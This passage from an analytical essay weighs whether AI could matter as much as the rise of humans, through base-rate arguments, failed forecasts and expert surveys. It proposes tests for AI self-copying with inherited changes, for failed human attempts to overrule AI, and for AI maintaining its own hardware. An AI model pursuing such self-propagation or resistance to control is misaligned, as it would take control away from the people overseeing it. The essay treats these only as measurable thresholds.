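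If an early stage can look unimportant, the comparison risks fitting any evidence, because a believer can always reply that we are still at the handaxe stage. People may then be using it more to express awe than to make a claim about the world. Vinge's slides jokingly describe the Singularity as "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism". Level 10 of the Technological Richter Scale has the same weakness when people use it to mean only that AI will be extremely important. Tying the comparison to control makes it much less vague, because electricity, farming and even explosive growth could all fail that test.

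### What would count as evidence

Any threshold involves judgement, but these would be demanding enough to exclude an ordinary technological boom.

| Criterion | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| Growth | World output grows by at least 30% a year for a decade, mainly because of AI |
| Inheritance | AI systems copy themselves, later copies inherit their changes, and the best spreaders become more common without people selecting them |
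| Control | People make a serious, organised attempt to overrule AI on something important, and fail |
| Permanence | AI systems can run, repair and replace their own hardware without human labour, and repeated attempts to restore human control fail |

Growth is the easiest criterion to check, although the threshold depends on which past transition AI is compared to. To match the jumps between Hanson's growth modes, the world economy would have to double every few weeks. A full decade of fast growth would help rule out a brief surge that ended when AI ran out of tasks to take over.

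To establish inheritance, researchers would need to do more than observe a single AI copying itself onto another computer. They would need to follow its descendants and show that inherited differences affect which ones spread. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable tests of this kind so that regulators can tell when a system is evolvable enough to need special controls.

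Control is harder to test, because people who are happy with an AI's decisions may never try to overrule it. Governments and companies could run drills. A ministry, for example, could switch off its AI systems for a week and see whether staff could still understand the decisions they faced and carry out different ones. Failing the drill would show dependence, which is weaker evidence of lost control than AI resisting the attempt, because people also depend on things that make no decisions, such as electricity.

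## How much precedent, failed forecasts and expert opinion should count

AI had reached none of these thresholds by December 2026, so the claim that it could matter as much as the rise of humans is still a forecast. Some people reject that forecast without examining AI itself, because hardly any generation lives through such a change and enthusiasts have been promising thinking machines since the 1950s. These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but how much doubt they justify depends on which past cases we compare AI with.

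### Why our time is unlikely to be special

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought the next few centuries would decide whether humanity survives, and that if it does, it could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill (2020) argued in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that the hinge claim is probably false. Five years later, he co-wrote the forecast of a century of progress in a decade.

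MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good someone could expect to do with a given amount of money or effort then. On this measure, the hinge claim is that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. Before looking at any evidence, he treats each of us as a random draw from all those people. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million.

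To raise that to 1 in 10, we would need evidence that is about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This ratio is called a Bayes factor. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The case for superintelligence rests mostly on informal arguments about the future, and MacAskill sees little reason to give them more weight than such a trial.

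A claim can be believable even if its starting odds are tiny. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has odds of about 1 in 10^68, but we still believe the order we see when someone deals it. If the cards came out in perfect order, though, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is suspicious in the same way, because faulty reasoning would explain our belief in it better than its truth would. Events around us are vivid, and people who want action against a danger have a motive to exaggerate it. He quotes the ancient Chinese philosopher Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was partly right, since the unification of China mattered for the next two thousand years, but he probably exaggerated.

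MacAskill also argues that people have become better at doing good as they have learned more, so later generations will probably be more influential than ours. An educated European in 1600, for example, believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea that an asteroid might wipe out humanity.

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that this second argument makes our generation the most influential so far, which is itself unlikely if we are random draws. He also objects that the first argument assumes a vast future population, when we don't know how many people will follow us. We should work out the odds for each possible population and average them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. In that case a million people are 1 in 7,700 of everyone left, so the overall chance is at least 1 in 77,000. With a trillion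 trillion people to come, MacAskill's method gives 1 in a million trillion. Mogensen's correction is right, but it supports Parfit's worry about extinction more than Vinge's forecast, because nearly all of the higher figure comes from futures in which humanity dies out.

The hinge argument also does not apply to part of Vinge's claim. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the whole human future but has no way of knowing it. He calls such a time pivotal but not influential, because nobody could use the opportunity on purpose. By that definition, the rise of humans was hardly influential. AI could therefore bring as large a change even if now is not an especially good time to spend money on the future.

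### How the choice of comparison sets the answer

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky says the biggest source of his past hesitation about the "most important century" hypothesis was its low starting odds. He puts the chance that we are living in that century at 15–30%. The lower end comes from three estimates: a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, at least a 50% chance that humans then stop being the main force in world events, and at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplied together, they give 1 in 6.

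Whether 15% is wildly high depends on what we compare this century with. The first two columns follow Karnofsky, and the third gives the Bayes factor needed to reach 15%.

| Comparison | Starting chance for this century | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| All the centuries of a civilisation that lasts billions of years | less than 1 in 10 million | more than 1.8 million |
| All of humanity's past, plus a future of the same length | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 180 to 18,000 |
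| The next 100 centuries, with a 10% chance that a galaxy-wide civilisation begins in one of them | 1 in 1,000 | 180 |

Every row addresses the same question, but the evidence required falls by a factor of 10,000 from the first row to the last. The last row is based partly on facts that the first leaves out, such as how early we are in any long future and how quickly technology now changes. MacAskill concedes much of this. He calls fast growth the strongest argument for the hinge claim, and says that anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should also think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in our 10,000-year period. Spread evenly over a hundred centuries, that is also 1 in 1,000 for ours. They still disagree about whether the arguments concerning AI are strong enough to raise the odds by a factor of 180, which is still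 more than "decisive" evidence requires.

Another approach estimates the chance of building such AI from how long people have been trying. Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, starts from an old rule for estimating the chance that the sun will fail to rise. If something has failed to happen n times in a row and we know nothing else, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at 1/(n + 2). Seventy years of failure since AI research began in 1956 would give a 1 in 72 chance of success in 2027 and about a 51% chance by 2100. If we count from the start of civilisation 10,000 years ago, the chance by 2100 drops below 1%.

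The sunrise rule is too generous at the start, since it would have given AI a 50% chance in the first year. Davidson replaces that figure with lower ones based on past research. He most trusts the comparison with other ambitious goals in science and engineering, which he thinks justifies at least a 5% chance of success in the first 50 years. According to Open Philanthropy, that means a chance of at least 1% by 2036 and at least 7% by 2100. His best guesses after considering other comparisons were 8% and 20%. If we count researchers and computing power instead of years, the start date also matters less, because nearly all of that effort is recent.

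Raising a probability from 20% to Karnofsky's two-thirds takes a Bayes factor of only 8. But Davidson's figures are just about when AI could do what people do, and most of what is surprising in Vinge's claim is about what would happen after that. We could compare AI with the eight major transitions in the history of life, which happened about once every 5 million centuries on average, or with farming and industry, which are two changes in about a hundred centuries. Using farming and industry makes Vinge's claim look much more likely, but both were smaller changes than the one he predicted.

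A starting probability helps catch overconfidence, but it should count for less as we get more direct evidence. We now have a lot of evidence about what AI can do but very little about whether people would lose control to it, so a low starting probability should still count heavily in judging whether they would.

### Forecasts that have come due

Past forecasts are a more concrete reason for doubt. The table lists the best known.

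| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1909 | Thought reaches its limit in 1921, or about 2025 on a slower schedule | Both dates passed without any visible limit |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do within twenty years | Missed in 1985, and still not true |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | Missed |
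| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and a surprise if after 2030 | Thirty years passed in 2023; the outer date is still open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | A machine passes a demanding Turing test by 2029, and the Singularity comes in 2045 | Both dates are still open |

Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, got the date badly wrong but the direction right. Machines have taken over more and more mental work since 1965, and AI can now prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. Good also got the date badly wrong and the direction right, but his error is more forgivable because he gave only better-than-even odds. Von Foerster's doomsday formula for population was wrong in a worse way, because it predicted that growth would speed up when it in fact slowed.

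Adams's predictions are hard to score. In *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* he wrote that thought might settle into a long stationary period, but also that people might gain control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale". These outcomes are nearly opposite, so almost any later history would fit one of them.

Past errors about timing should make us distrust precise dates, including those that have not passed yet. Simon allowed twenty years, and 61 have passed, so his estimate was too short by a factor of at least three. If Vinge's estimate of thirty years was too short by the same factor, his event would happen in about 2085. But missed dates are only weak evidence that something will never happen. They would be stronger evidence if the intermediate steps had also failed to appear.

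Vinge named some of these steps in advance, which few forecasters do. He expected that if machines were never going to match the brain, computer hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work. Instead, computing power per dollar has risen more than ten-thousandfold since 2005. He also expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs until "true technological unemployment" arrived. Automation is reaching those jobs, but mass unemployment has not followed.

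Vinge acknowledged the bad record, noting the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He gave a specific range of dates so that his own forecast could not keep being postponed. Karnofsky thinks people exaggerate the record. He cites a review of past forecasts which found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. On this account, the field made one big mistake and learned from it, although individual enthusiasts kept making optimistic forecasts.

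Lists like this one are also biased, because bold forecasts are more memorable than cautious ones. People who predicted limits on what machines could do have been wrong too, as Narayanan seems to have been about mathematical discovery.

### A dispute about history as much as AI

Fisher and Severini think technical expertise can't settle the debate over how much AI will change society. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect profound change, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists call this change inevitable, and weak ones call it probable. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts but expect progress to level off, while strong sceptics doubt that anyone can make such forecasts.

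In their view, the two sides give different answers to three questions that science cannot decide:

- Is intelligence possible outside biology, and would we recognise it?
- Over what period can we sensibly predict technology?
- Do innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold them back, keep level with them or fall behind?

A transformationalist has to defend the claims that machines can be intelligent, that patterns from the distant past still hold, and that progress will remain exponential. Someone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be certain of all three. Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden, and that the strongest form of their view relies on something more like faith than science.

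Fisher and Severini are right about inevitability. Someone who is 90% sure of each of three independent answers should be only 73% sure of the conclusion. But the weaker claim needs less than they require. Karnofsky defines transformative AI by what it does, so a machine doesn't have to be truly intelligent to qualify. The argument that AI would break with past trends doesn't depend on those trends continuing. Confident sceptics also have to justify their view, because putting the chance of transformation at 1% is as precise a claim as putting it at 99%.

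Better measurements could also reduce some of the disagreement. For example, nobody yet has good measurements of the quantities that determine whether innovations outpace bottlenecks in AI research, so people rely on their view of history instead, as Fisher and Severini say.

### The charges of faith and self-interest

Critics have often called the Singularity a religious idea, and they can cite much of what Kurzweil has said. He has called it humanity's destiny and said that the purpose of technological change is to spread order through the universe. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet". Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, rejected Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that relying on surveys brought the same ideas back in, because Singularity thinking had influenced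 many of the respondents.

The charge that these views resemble religion works against claims about destiny, which no observation could refute, but not against the claim that AI could do most research, which is true or false whatever its believers hope for. Vinge held an apocalyptic-sounding view and still exposed it to evidence by listing signs that would show he was wrong. Resemblance to religion is a reason to check for wishful thinking, much as MacAskill recommends, and Karnofsky accepts that most people who have thought their cause hugely important must have been wrong.

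Self-interest is a better reason to be cautious about particular speakers. AI companies need investors, who are more likely to fund a product that might transform civilisation than a useful office tool. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, said in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen. But almost anyone can be accused of self-interest. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, has called some of the people who warn about it "self-interested opportunists" who would profit from regulation.

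If working in the industry distorted people's judgment, we would expect its staff to forecast faster progress than outsiders. The largest continuing survey of experts, described in the next part, found hardly any such difference. Its organisers compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on each question. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. However, only about a quarter of the industry group worked for the five leading AI companies, so the result is better evidence about the industry in general than about the people who run it.

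What people believe about AI can also affect how it develops. Fisher and Severini argue that if advanced AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was and raced to build it first. A forecast might then turn out to be correct as much because people acted on it as because its reasoning was sound.

### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of experts in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters" and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research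 agency. They serve as a check on the experts because they have shown skill at forecasting but don't necessarily know much about AI.

In April and May 2026, the panel estimated AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (the level of electricity), 24% to level 9, and 11% to level 10 (the level of the rise of humans). That leaves about 30% for lower levels. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5% to the same three levels.

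The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. The table compares the average level expected by people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters changed their answers the most and nearly caught up with the experts. In 2025, many of them thought a technology of the decade was the most likely outcome, but by 2026 their most common choice was a technology of the century. But among experts and superforecasters together, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one level. The public's answers hardly changed and remained well below those of both groups.

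The experts' average of about 8, a level comparable to electricity, doesn't show how much of the expected impact comes from less likely outcomes. If each level means ten times the impact of the one below, an 11% chance of level 10 contributes about 30 times as much to the expected impact as a 35% chance of level 8, and level 10 alone would account for about four-fifths of the total. The scale is too rough to take that figure literally, but someone deciding how seriously to take AI should give more weight to the 11% chance of level 10 than to the average.

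The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI that could outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that it did, they gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Combining the figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which is much later than Vinge or Kurzweil predicted but well within the lifetimes of people now at school.

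### What economists have said

Economists have a reputation for doubting these claims, so the Forecasting Research Institute studied them separately. Its *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 prominent economists, along with 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, 401 ordinary Americans and 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting. The institute wanted to know what economists expect AI to do to the American economy and why, since prominent predictions range from mass job losses to a modest rise in productivity.

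Karger and Kuusela (2026) led the work and published it as a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. Open Philanthropy funded it with a grant. Karnofsky used to run Open Philanthropy, which also published much of the case for explosive growth, so critics may suspect the funder of wanting a particular answer. But the authors came from the Chicago Fed, Yale, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania, and the forecasts can eventually be checked against economic data. The survey closed at the end of February 2026, before most of that year's advances in AI.

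In July, a four-sentence public letter organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution", and much faster. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, along with some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

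The letter is weaker evidence than the list of names suggests, because the signers agreed only that these things "may" and "could" happen. Someone who thought the chance was 5% could have signed it. Daron Acemoglu did sign, although his own estimate of AI's effect on productivity was under 1% over ten years. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports him saying that recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption, and that he wants to redirect AI to benefit workers. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said economists were "driving in the fog". The letter therefore shows that many leading economists no longer dismiss a change larger than the industrial revolution, but not how likely they think it is.

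### How far to trust the numbers

The first report misstated one of the panel's most quoted results. It said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose that description in 2030. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why the two figures can differ.

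Suppose, adapting titotal's numbers, that an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also expects 90% of panelists to say it happened if it does, and 20% to say so if it doesn't. The expert should then predict an average share of 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%), while still thinking rapid progress has only a 23% chance. The question and its scenarios were three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it, so we can't be sure what the answers mean.

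The institute corrected the wording but defended the question, arguing that researchers can later count how panelists vote, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a fair reason to include such a question, but titotal is right that the survey should also have asked for the probability directly. The error doesn't affect the Richter Scale results, because that question asked for the probability of each level.

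Wording can have far larger effects. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that even the "slow" scenario described remarkably capable AI, which may have made people think faster progress was normal. Bouchard also cited a 2023 survey on existential risk by the same institute, in which different wording changed people's estimate 750,000-fold. Effects this large are most likely for tiny probabilities of events that nobody has experienced. An 11% chance of level 10 is much larger, but nobody has experienced that event either.

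Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. In 1992 most participants in a workshop agreed that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but Vinge pointed out that the workshop was called "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks". Fisher and Severini make a similar complaint about the surveys Bostrom used. In the more recent one, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. The new panel chose its experts by professional standing, which reduces this problem but can't remove it, since people who find AI forecasts pointless are less likely to spend three years making them.

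Agreement within a panel is also less reassuring than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that people who gave similar numbers often had conflicting reasons. Some thought the boom in data centres was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without extra staff. The numbers also often varied widely. In 2025 a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30% or less.

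### What the first results suggest

Some of the panel's forecasts can already be checked, and they were mostly too cautious about what AI could do. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Only 23% of experts expected AI to saturate the FrontierMath test by the end of 2030, but it saturated even the hardest tier in September 2026. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had already measured one of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

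An earlier tournament gave a similar result. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, and experts in the field had given 24.6%. These figures may make the forecasters look worse than they were, because they include only the advances that occurred. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten events a 10% chance each should expect one of them to happen. To judge the forecasters fairly, we would also need their estimates for advances that did not happen.

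The panel underestimated AI's test results, but it may not have underestimated AI's effect on the world. Years can pass between a new ability and its widespread use, and forecasts about impact in 2040 can't be checked yet. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, most of which had answers within about a year. Their skill at forecasting fourteen years ahead is unknown.

The spring survey also came before the autumn's mathematical results, which changed some people's minds. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many leading AI researchers, had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics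 was a major reason for his new forecast.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote one of the main economic arguments for explosive growth, remained more cautious. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, which is still earlier than the panel's median of 2050 for a less demanding kind of AI.

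Patel's forecast depends on other fields following mathematics. AI research is a promising candidate, because researchers can test much of their work by running code. Medicine is a poor candidate because clinical trials take years, but slow trials alone would not make the forecast wrong, since it is about expertise. The forecast will also be one of the first that can be checked. If AI still can't match the best AI researchers at the end of 2028, Patel will have made the same kind of mistake as Simon, over a much shorter period.
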